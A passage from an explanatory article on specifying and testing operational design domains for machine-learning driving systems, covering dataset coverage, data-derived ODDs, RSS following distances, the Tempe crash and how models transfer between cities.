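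A pair may also count as covered with only a single image, which is weak evidence about everything else that varies within the pair. Coverage measures only the listed attributes, so if the position of lorries is not listed, a dataset can reach 100% even if lorries keep to the right in nearly every recording.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025), which applies coverage to networks that plan a vehicle's path, describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One is the share of the ODD that the recordings cover. The other is the share of recorded driving that fits the listed scenario categories, and a low value means that the roads contained situations missing from the list.

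Engineers can also compare training data with test data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* uses the proportion of combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data. If the test data contain 700 pairs and 35 of them never occur in training, the value is 0.05. A value of 0 means that the test data contain no new pairs, so a good test result would be little evidence of how well the network handles new pairs.

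### Tracing data in both directions

Coverage figures require a record of which images belong to which part of the ODD. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral research plan published in June 2026, Rabe proposes a formal link between the two. Rabe describes the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the possible movements of the automated vehicle, those of other road users, and an environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints remove implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway.

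A "support function" assigns to each scenario the data points that show it. Engineers can use it to check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the amounts of data across scenarios represent the ODD without bias.

If a manufacturer wants to raise its rain limit from 5 to 8 mm/h, engineers can use the link between scenarios and images to list the new scenarios and find those without images. They can also look for images that belong to no scenario. Either such an image is irrelevant or the ODD omits something that occurs on real roads. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) had already given this kind of impact analysis as one reason to keep data traceable.

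Rabe's workflow has five steps. Engineers describe the ODD in ordinary language, divide it into dimensions such as weather and road type, write formal scenarios, and analyse an existing dataset against them. Finally, they remove unneeded data and collect what is missing.

In the abstract, Rabe promises a much smaller dataset with the same performance, but has not yet reported any figures and lists trials on three public driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) as future work. The traceability is useful even without the reduction. Removing data is risky, because engineers need images from just outside the ODD, such as those taken in rain at 6 mm/h, to test how the system behaves near its limit.

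### Taking the limits from recordings

So far the ODD has come first and the data second. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the order. They start with recorded conditions that belong in the ODD and treat each as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around each point xᵢ they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The degree to which a new condition x belongs to the ODD is

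α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If only two recorded points are close enough to matter, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, then α(x) = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The condition x is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out valid recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions. They add any conditions known to lie outside the ODD as counterexamples, and the method shrinks the nearby functions until α is low there.

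They tested the method on simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which they already knew the correct ODD. The vertical version had 622,110 recorded points and the horizontal one 385,925. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method admitted were inside the known ODD. However, at a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of valid recordings, it admitted only 59% of the test conditions inside the known ODD for the vertical version, and 46% for the horizontal one. The aircraft never entered large parts of the permitted domain during the recordings.

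In another test, they removed a region from the vertical data. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the remaining points, wrongly admitted 54.7% of new points from that region. Their method admitted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after they supplied counterexamples.

The argument for deriving an ODD from recordings is that they contain interactions between conditions, such as night and rain, including ones experts haven't thought of. Engineers can also update the ODD when new data arrive. The method could help with older systems whose limits nobody documented properly.

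The objection to deriving an ODD from a dataset is that the ODD inherits the dataset's gaps and the recorded drivers' habits. If the recording cars never met snow, the derived ODD excludes snow, even if the system could handle it. If their drivers often followed the car ahead too closely, the ODD includes short following distances. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their ODD reflects where data are dense, and they rely on a separate assessment to determine which conditions are safe.

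Even when experts write the ODD, the available data can determine its limits. Cappi and colleagues restricted their ODD to clear daylight only because they generated their runway images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. When they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can show other weather, the restriction became obsolete.

When the data lack a condition such as snow, the manufacturer can exclude it from the ODD. As with any restrictive ODD, the system can then be used less often but is no less safe, provided the vehicle can detect snow and respect the limit.

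The replies about habits are weaker. Engineers can add close following as a counterexample, but only if they already know it is a problem. Christensen and colleagues also present their method as a supplement to expert knowledge and one piece of evidence in a wider safety case. This is reasonable, but an expert may share the habits in the data and see nothing odd in them. A habit that no attribute measures, such as how lorries use their lanes, cannot appear in the derived ODD.

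If engineers derive the ODD from the training data, checking whether the data cover it is nearly worthless, because they will do so almost by construction. The method seems most useful for comparison with an ODD that experts have written separately. The engineers need more data for any conditions that the experts permit but the recordings lack, and they should find out why any recordings go beyond the experts' limits.

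### Drawing tests from a distribution

Two datasets can have the same coverage but contain very different proportions of rain. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that the specification should therefore include how often each condition occurs, which amounts to adding an operational profile to the ODD.

Wiesbrock's introductory example is a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither figure describes the network's performance in Germany. Combinatorial selection has the same weakness, because it chooses images to fill combinations without considering how common those combinations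 are.

A real ODD has too many combinations of attribute values for anyone to write down the probability of each by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify only how common each value is and how some attributes depend on others, for instance that warm weather is more likely in summer. Software uses this information to build a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, and draws test cases from it. The worked example, a railway with weather, track, signals and level crossings, shows that such a model can be built, but it is not a trial with a road vehicle. Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models gave better results than combinatorial selection.

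Drawing tests at random makes it possible to say when to stop. If p̂ is the measured failure rate, d the permitted error in that measurement, and z a constant for the chosen confidence (1.96 for 95%), the number of tests must be at least

n = (z / d)² × p̂

To measure a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within 0.0005, a tester needs (1.96 / 0.0005)² × 0.001, or about 15,400 tests. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million with the same relative precision takes 15.4 million tests, so Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation.

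Engineers can reuse existing test results by sorting them into the classes of the model and weighting each class by its real frequency. But weighting cannot make up for a class with no tests, and the result for a class with only three tests remains uncertain whatever its weight.

Proportional sampling produces few tests of rare conditions. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 situations would turn up only once or twice in 15,400 tests. Wiesbrock uses a hypothetical system to show how an average can conceal excessive errors in one group. The system must miss no more than 1 in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock proposes setting the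 requirement for each group and drawing separate tests within it. The same approach would work for heavy rain at night, provided someone has recognized that it needs its own requirement.

Checking whether data match the intended proportions is also less straightforward than it looks. Stefani and colleagues compare the two distributions one attribute at a time. They reject the common chi-squared test for large datasets, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one of their measures:

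D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the intended share of a value and Q(x) is its share in the data. D is 0 when the two match. Under the proposed engineering guidance, a D below 0.05 is excellent and one from 0.05 to 0.15 is good. Suppose 20% of driving should be in rain but only 5% of the data are. Then D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05), or about 0.14, which counts as good. Yet for the hypothetical system that made ten times as many errors in rain, raising the share of rain from 5% to 20% nearly doubled the overall error rate. A threshold for the divergence therefore needs to account for how much worse the system performs in the underrepresented condition.

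Stefani and colleagues recommend taking the intended proportions from real-world data where they exist, then from simulations, then from physically plausible assumptions, and finally from expert judgement or existing standards. Real-world data are open to the same objection as data-derived ODDs, since data from a fleet that mostly drives on weekday mornings will under-represent night driving.

Wiesbrock's criterion for how finely to divide the conditions is to keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, but Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly ever do this systematically. It is especially hard for a learned function, whose failures may depend on unlisted attributes. For example, reweighting old results for a rainier city is accurate only if the system fails as often in that city's rain as it did in rain during the original tests. The failure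 rate may differ if drivers there behave differently in the rain.

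## Unstated assumptions, especially about other road users

An ODD would not normally state that drivers in a new city must behave in the rain as drivers did during the tests. This is an implicit assumption, meaning a condition that safety depends on but that appears in no requirement. Implicit assumptions can be about anything, including the road surface or the car's own brakes. Those about other road users are especially easy to miss because the engineers are usually drivers too and make the same assumptions. For example, most drivers expect the car ahead not to stop abruptly, and have never had a reason to write this down.

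### How assumptions get in

Some assumptions enter through the requirements. Suppose the car is required to give way to pedestrians at marked crossings. Engineers can meet this requirement fully and test it thoroughly without considering people who cross elsewhere.

Training data and labels introduce further unstated assumptions. If the recording cars mostly drove where people cross at traffic lights, the network has few examples of someone stepping out between parked cars. If an annotator must label a person pushing a bicycle as either a pedestrian or a cyclist, the choice indirectly affects how the car predicts that person will move, since the software may expect cyclists to ride along the lane.

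A third source of unstated assumptions is the model that predicts where other road users will go or plans the car's path. If it always predicts that a cyclist will continue along the lane, it has a built-in assumption that cyclists do not cross the road. If the model is learned, this assumption may not be written down anywhere.

Engineers need to know where an unstated assumption comes from to fix it correctly. A new requirement does not change a network trained on the old data, and thousands of new images of people crossing between junctions will not help if the planner does not account for such crossings.

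### What developers reported in 2022

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people about how they define the operating conditions for driving functions that use machine learning. Seven worked for two suppliers in Sweden and the United States, and four for three carmakers, one each from Sweden, China and Japan. The other two worked for a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. Four interviewees later formed a focus group, and the published findings include only the themes that a majority of the group accepted.

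One of these themes was that people had to make assumptions about the operating conditions but did not always record them as assumptions, so a developer reading the specification could not tell a guess from an established fact. A typical assumption was that some measured quantity changes linearly. In traffic, this might mean expecting a car that is slowing steadily to keep slowing at the same rate, which is wrong as soon as its driver brakes harder.

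Function developers, who build the driving software, often had little part in defining its operating conditions. The person who wrote the requirements often had no direct contact with the person who implemented them, and some changes in the operating conditions became apparent only during development. As a result, the specification also lacked the developers' knowledge of what the technology could do.

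Even the order of work varied. One interviewee started from use cases, explored the conditions in which they occur, and derived the ODD from those conditions. Another started from an ODD and adjusted it and the use cases until they matched. Heyn and colleagues point out that choosing the training data also limits a learned function to the conditions in those data, often without anyone stating this. The choice of data can therefore set limits that neither process has addressed.

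The study is small and mostly reflects one supplier's experience. It also predates ISO 34503 and ASAM OpenODD, which address the interviewees' unanimous complaint that the ODD had no standard format. But a common format does not ensure that anyone records their assumptions, and the standard taxonomies provide few ways to record assumptions about behaviour.

### Why the ODD leaves out behaviour

In PAS 1883, Khastgir described traffic by its density, volume and flow rate, the types of road user present, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. The types must include vulnerable road users and animals, but no attribute covers what road users do. Engineers may add what the automated vehicle itself can do, such as changing lanes.

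ISO leaves the behaviour of other road users to test scenarios rather than the ODD, which is sensible. If an ODD excluded people crossing away from marked crossings, the car would leave its ODD just as someone stepped out, too late for a handover. Behaviour also depends partly on the automated car, since how it signals may affect whether another driver makes room for it. However, this means an ODD can cover the whole taxonomy and still contain nothing about how people drive or walk.

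This omission caused a problem in 2026, when a working group of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) was drafting guidance on the new UN rules for automated driving. The draft listed "no new behaviours or traffic flows" among the conditions for using an existing ODD in a new area. In April, WMG, the University of Warwick group to which Khastgir belonged when writing PAS 1883, submitted a proposal titled *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). WMG objected that the condition was factually incorrect because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. It proposed referring instead to traffic density and types of dynamic element, and mentioning behaviour alongside traffic laws.

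By the summer, the draft text reflected that distinction. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer might not need to change the ODD for a new area, but it would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the system has been shown to handle. The safety case is the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The passage was still in square brackets, and a July proposal sought to remove them. UNECE intends the guidance to explain the rules without adding obligations.

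Tests can also account for how other road users behave. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that tests cover a sufficiently broad range of the real behaviours of other road users relevant to the ODD. According to UNECE, experts met in May 2026 and discussed a proposal to count animals as "other road users". Some asked whether an automated car would then have to respond to insects. Experts also noted that the draft UN regulation already has a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours.

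### Assumptions about movement in IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists what developers must make assumptions about. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's overview of the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

The standard describes common situations and identifies the movements that need an assumed limit in each. When the car follows another road user, the developer must assume a limit on how hard that road user can brake. When a pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road, the developer must assume limits on that person's speed and response time, and consider that they may be crossing against the signal.

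Developers must choose the assumed values themselves, and the published evidence varies widely. In IEEE's review of 30 documents, average walking speeds at crosswalks include 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, while one source gives a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers. If a pedestrian 5 metres from the path of a car moves towards it at 1.5 m/s, they reach it in 3.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 46 metres. At 4.6 m/s, the pedestrian takes 1.1 seconds and the car covers 15 metres. The highest speed in the review is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a car that allowed for it would have to drive very slowly past every occupied pavement.

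One way to choose limits is to measure traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives them from recordings of four scenarios and leaves motorways, roundabouts and hidden road users for later work. These limits reflect only the drivers and pedestrians who were recorded, and an ODD derived from recordings has the same weakness.

The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group states that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe with each other. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard does not specify how the ODD should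 affect the assumptions. A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers guidance on identifying the relevant scenarios and ODDs and on choosing and validating the values.

### How one assumption changes a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a driving rule that expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they argue that a car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could never leave the car park. RSS therefore requires a car to allow only for reasonable worst cases in other drivers' behaviour.

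One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time, and then brakes by at least b_r. The value b_f is the hardest braking that it assumes the front car will do. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while braking.

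Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s² and b_r 5 m/s². The rear car then needs 15 + 0.25 + 31²/10, or about 111 metres, to stop. The required gap depends on what it assumes about the car in front:

| Assumed braking of the front car (b_f) | Front car's stopping distance | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 36 m | 1.2 |
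| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 55 m | 1.8 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 66 m | 2.2 |
| Stops instantly | 0 m | 111 m | 3.7 |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 36 metres, based on the assumption that the front car will brake at 6 m/s² at most, the gap is 30 metres too short when the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the formula's worst case, the rear car would hit the stationary front car at about 62 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows the rule will never hit the car in front, but the proof holds only if the front car does not reverse and brakes no harder than an assumed maximum, b_f. They acknowledge that a higher b_f covers more real cases but makes the car more defensive. At the extreme, the car would treat every car ahead as stationary, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the 111-metre gap. They therefore want regulators to set reasonable values. IEEE cites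 as one precedent a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

RSS does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can use it to check the output of a learned planner without understanding its weights. The check still needs correct information about what is on the road and where it is going, and in a fatal 2018 crash the car's software did not work out either in time.

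### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

Uber had limited its tests there to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph. It excluded heavy rain and snow but not darkness. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a mapped route and a dry road, so it was within these declared limits.

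The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or unknown object, and predicted its path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it would generally expect a vehicle to continue along its lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal, although the software could predict that they would cross if it consistently classified them as pedestrians and measured their movement. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its previous positions. NTSB gives this sequence for the woman in Tempe:

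| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Along that lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
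| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The operator was looking down and did not brake until after the impact.

All three sources of assumptions appear in this case. The prediction model assigned a pedestrian a goal only near a crosswalk, and NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". None of the four classes obviously fit someone walking with a bicycle. The requirement to suppress braking depended on an attentive operator.

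Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, and the company trained operators for this hazard. The software therefore relied on an assumption that people elsewhere in the company knew to be false. Interviewees in the 2022 study described a similar separation between the people who knew the operating conditions and those who built the functions.

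The missing goal only partly explains the crash. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by a mobile phone and failed to monitor the road. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Adding the missing goal might not have prevented the crash by itself, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

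After the crash, Uber changed its software to treat crossing between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed. In a simulation with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the company had made several changes, the result does not show how much difference the new goal made.

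### Wheelchair users

The Tempe crash involved an unexpected movement, but unstated assumptions can also be about who is on the road. An ODD that permits "vulnerable road users" includes wheelchair users, even if the training data contain very few of them, just as an ODD that permits "rain" without qualification includes heavy rain.

Engineers often cannot check this from a dataset's labels. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people using mobility aids, reviews existing driving and pedestrian datasets and finds that they lack detailed categories for these people. A more specialised collection has over 17,000 images and separate labels for people in wheelchairs, on crutches and with walking frames. But according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), it covers only indoor scenes such as hospitals.

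Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people labelled "pedestrian", 20 of them in wheelchairs. A detector finds 95% of the others but only half of the wheelchair users. Its overall detection rate is 94.9%, compared with 95% if the wheelchair users were left out. Unless wheelchair users have their own label, nobody can calculate the detection rate for them separately.

Recent results provide little evidence about detection on the road. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition models to identify the type of wheelchair, so that automated vehicles can accommodate different designs. They trained the models on an existing dataset and tested them on 467 new images. Three convolutional networks did well on clean images but worse under strong blur. Finding a wheelchair user in traffic is a different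 task, but the result is a reason to test it with blurred images too, since rain on the lens or fast movement can blur a picture.

A driving function that detects a person may still make wrong assumptions about how that person will move. A wheelchair user may travel in the road where the kerb has no ramp, and a parked car can hide a seated person for longer than it would hide a standing adult. Children pose similar problems because they are small and may run out suddenly, for instance near a stopped school bus.

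### Whether a list can ever be complete

One objection to writing down assumptions is that the list can never be finished. The developers whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed thought it impossible to list every scenario in an ODD, and knew of no standard way to show that an ODD was complete. The problem is worse for a learned function, because nobody knows how many habits of other road users it relies on. A long list may even do harm if reviewers check every item and stop looking for missing ones.

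Even a standard written by specialists can leave gaps. In IEEE's overview, the scenario for pedestrians crossing the road covers people who are in or near a crosswalk, or about to enter one. The crash in Tempe happened 380 feet (about 116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. IEEE warns that its scenarios are not exhaustive, but a developer who used only this one could, like Uber, fail to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

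A list of assumptions does not need an entry for every event. A limit of 8 m/s² on the front car's braking covers every way of braking up to that rate, including a sudden stop and a series of short taps on the pedal, but it covers only braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first derived their rule on the assumption that cars never drive backwards, and then needed a further definition for cars moving towards each other.

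Writing an assumption down also makes it more likely that someone will check it against real traffic. If a manufacturer assumes that cars in front brake at no more than 8 m/s², it can count how often they brake harder. If this happens once in 100,000 braking events, a fleet that observes 10 million events will record about 100 cases. Many of these would not cause a crash, because the formula also assumes that the rear car accelerates before it responds and then brakes only moderately. But 100 cases would help the manufacturer decide whether to change the limit.

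Some omissions are also easy to find. Uber's own operator training covered people crossing between junctions, so the company did not need a complete theory of pedestrian behaviour to discover that this happens. Comparing the software's assumptions with training material, incident reports and drivers' notes is an obvious first step for any manufacturer.

Habits that a network has learned without anyone noticing are much harder to find. Engineers can change one habit at a time in simulation, for example by moving lorries into a different lane, and check whether performance falls, but they have to think of the habit first. For test coverage more generally, the European Commission proposes considering the environment, the vehicle's competencies, scenario types and the rules of the road together, and accepts that none is sufficient alone.

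The objection is therefore a good reason to reject any safety case that claims to list every assumption, but it does not justify leaving out the known ones. A manufacturer can instead claim that it knows of no others, provided it explains how it looked for them.

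## Regional differences and the move to a new place

A learned habit that went unnoticed in one city can cause trouble in another, where people may drive and walk differently. Suppose a robotaxi's ODD covers city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain of up to 5 mm/h. The robotaxi has driven well in city A, and its operator wants to start a service in city B, which has the same road types, speed limits and kinds of weather. Is the robotaxi still inside its ODD there?

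If the ODD contains only those attributes, the robotaxi is inside it in city B, because every statement in the specification can be as true of a street in B as of one in A. If the ODD also names city A, as J3016 allows, the robotaxi is outside it in B, but engineers cannot tell from the name what might go wrong there.

Being inside the ODD does not make the robotaxi as safe in B as in A. Let P_A(c) and P_B(c) be the shares of driving in condition c in the two cities, and r_A(c) and r_B(c) the rates of serious errors in that condition. The overall error rate changes by

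R_B − R_A = Σ [P_B(c) − P_A(c)] · r_A(c) + Σ P_B(c) · [r_B(c) − r_A(c)]

The first sum is the effect of a different operational profile. In the earlier hypothetical example, rain went from 5% to 20% of the system's driving and its overall rate rose from 1.45 to 2.8, so this sum is 1.35. Suppose the system also does worse in B under the same listed conditions, with 1.2 errors per million kilometres instead of 1 on dry roads, and 15 instead of 10 in rain. The overall rate is then 0.80 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 15 = 3.96, and the second sum is 1.16.

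An operator can estimate the first sum from weather records and old test results before any car arrives in B. The second depends on how the system handles B's signs, laws and drivers, so the operator needs evidence from B or a similar place.

### Four kinds of difference

| Kind | Example | Is it in a typical ODD? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Shape of stop signs, length of cars | Signs and markings often are, car sizes rarely |
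| Legal | Whether a driver may turn right at a red light | Only indirectly, if the ODD names a place |
| Behavioural | The gap a driver accepts before pulling out | No |
| Operational profile | Share of driving in rain or among cyclists | No |

Driver behaviour can differ between places without changing the COD. Suppose drivers in A wait for a gap of at least 5 seconds before pulling out of a side street, while drivers in B accept 3 seconds. The robotaxi, approaching at 50 km/h, is 4 seconds, or about 56 metres, away. A prediction model trained in A would predict that the waiting driver will stay, but in B the driver pulls out. Informal signals cause a similar problem because a flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" in one place and "I'm not stopping" in another.

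### A detector that expected German cars

An early cross-country study found that differences in car size had a large effect on detection. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar-based car detectors on five datasets and tested each on all five. The German data came from drives around Karlsruhe in daylight and clear weather.

A detector trained on German data was tested on Waymo's data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, it scored 45.2 out of 100 when its predicted boxes were judged from above, and 11.9 when their height also counted. A detector trained on the Waymo data scored 90.1 and 85.3 on the same two measures.

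The best-selling car in Germany was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while in the United States it was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long. The detector had learned to draw boxes of German size, and the test counted a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by more than 70%. Suppose a predicted box lies entirely inside the true one and has 80% of its length, 90% of its width and 90% of its height. The overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% when measured from above, which passes, but 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65% in three dimensions, which fails. The detector therefore probably detected many of the cars that the test counted as missed, although planning still requires knowing where a car ends.

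Wang, Chen and colleagues report that correcting for average car size, which is available from sales or registration data, raised the three-dimensional score by 41.4 points. However, the datasets differed in sensors as well as country. The same German-trained detector scored 81.7 in the bird's-eye view on another company's data from Palo Alto, which borders Mountain View.

### Newer tests of perception and prediction

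Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided the sensor problem in *CityGen* by using a single dataset, nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. They trained camera-based models on data from both cities or from Singapore alone, and tested them on data from Boston. In a third version, they first trained the models on images generated to look like Boston and match a given layout of lanes and vehicles.

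| Result in Boston | Both cities | Singapore only | Singapore and generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection score | 16.45 | 10.18 | 13.06 |
| Overlap of predicted and true view from above | 76.0% | 43.5% | 50.8% |
| Distance of planned path from the human driver's | 0.87 m | 1.05 m | 0.98 m |
| Collision rate of planned paths | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

The generated images recovered nearly half of the loss in detection but less than a quarter of the loss in the view from above. Differences in appearance, such as in buildings, plants and light, therefore seem to explain part of the gap. Some of the gain came from having more images, since images generated from descriptions of Singapore also raised the detection score, to 11.24.

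The models trained on Singapore alone also had less than half as many real images. That probably matters less than the lack of Boston images, because halving the real data for the third version lowered its detection score only from 13.06 to 12.49. Small differences in the collision figures may mean little, because the planner trained with generated images did slightly better than the one trained with real images of Boston.

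Predicting where road users will go depends more directly on their habits. In *Beyond Features* (2025), Demmler, Häringer and colleagues at Bosch trained a prediction model on recordings from Stuttgart in Germany, Sunnyvale in California, or both. The model makes six guesses about where each road user will be after six seconds. The table gives the average distance between the true position and the nearest guess.

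| Training data | Error in Stuttgart | Error in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.71 m | 0.58 m |
| Stuttgart | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 m | 0.71 m |

The Stuttgart model was as accurate in Sunnyvale as the local model, while the Sunnyvale model did badly in Stuttgart. The Sunnyvale dataset was smaller and contained more motorway driving, so it was less varied. This may explain the gap without any difference in driving culture. Adding the German data also improved predictions in Sunnyvale, which is good evidence for training on data from more than one country.

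Demmler and colleagues also tested a model trained on Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities with few roundabouts. At a roundabout in the Bosch data, the model struggled to keep its predicted paths on the road. An ODD can list roundabouts, so a specification could identify this gap before deployment. Driving habits are harder to separate from road layout. *COTTA* (2026) applies a US-trained predictor to Korean roads and presents the contribution of national driving behaviour as a hypothesis.

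### Driving in an unfamiliar city

End-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned path, have also done worse outside the places where they were trained. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only in Boston. Its paths differed from the human driver's on average by 0.61 metres in Boston and by between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore.

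The collision rate of the planned paths was 0.01% in Boston, and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts of Queenstown, One-North and Holland Village. The differences between the Singapore districts suggest that even a single city may be too large an area for judging performance. Adjusting the model while it ran reversed between 8% and 46% of the increase in collisions. In *RoCA* (2025), an added module cut the collision rate of a Boston-trained planner in Singapore to 0.211%, less than half the original planner's rate.

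Singapore's streets might be harder for any model, including a local one. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing local and foreign models in the same place. They trained one model on 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore, then tested each in simulation. A drive succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal in time.

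In Singapore, the local model succeeded in 55.5% of drives and the Boston model in 42.3%. In Boston, the local model succeeded in 55.8% and the Singapore model in 36.7%. These research models are far too unreliable for real roads, even in their own cities, but the comparison is fairer than most because both were trained on the same amount of data.

The difference in driving side explains little of the drop in performance. When the team mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, the Boston model's success rate rose only to 44.0%. On the original map, the model left the road in 36.0% of drives and collided in 3.9%, which suggests that unfamiliar road layouts were the main problem. The driving side still mattered in some cases. In one simulated scene in Boston, a vehicle run by the Singapore model drifted to the left and hit another vehicle head-on.

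Wang, Rahmani and colleagues then adapted the Boston model without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. They gave it Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and trained copies of it by having them drive among one another. The best versions succeeded in 87% to 94% of drives.

However, the same model controlled all the moving vehicles in this test, so the test could not show whether it would misjudge Singaporean drivers. In a separate test, the other vehicles repeated recorded human journeys and did not react to the model. Success rates fell, although the adapted versions still did much better than the original. The team acknowledges that a map cannot easily capture local driving culture.

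Some driving models perform almost as well in a new place as models whose training included that place. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Intuition trained driving models entirely in simulation, with varied traffic on real maps and no recordings of human driving. They scored how closely the resulting traffic resembled real traffic. In Singapore, a model trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747, while one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. The first model had not been trained on traffic that keeps to the left, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to follow the lanes on the map.

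This result is evidence against the idea that every city needs its own training. But the simulator gave the models the exact positions of all objects, so they never had to recognize unfamiliar signs or car shapes. Each comparison also used only about 100 scenes. And the models never learned from human drivers, so they had no local habits to transfer to a new place. The result is therefore a poor guide to models trained on recordings of human driving.

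### Local laws

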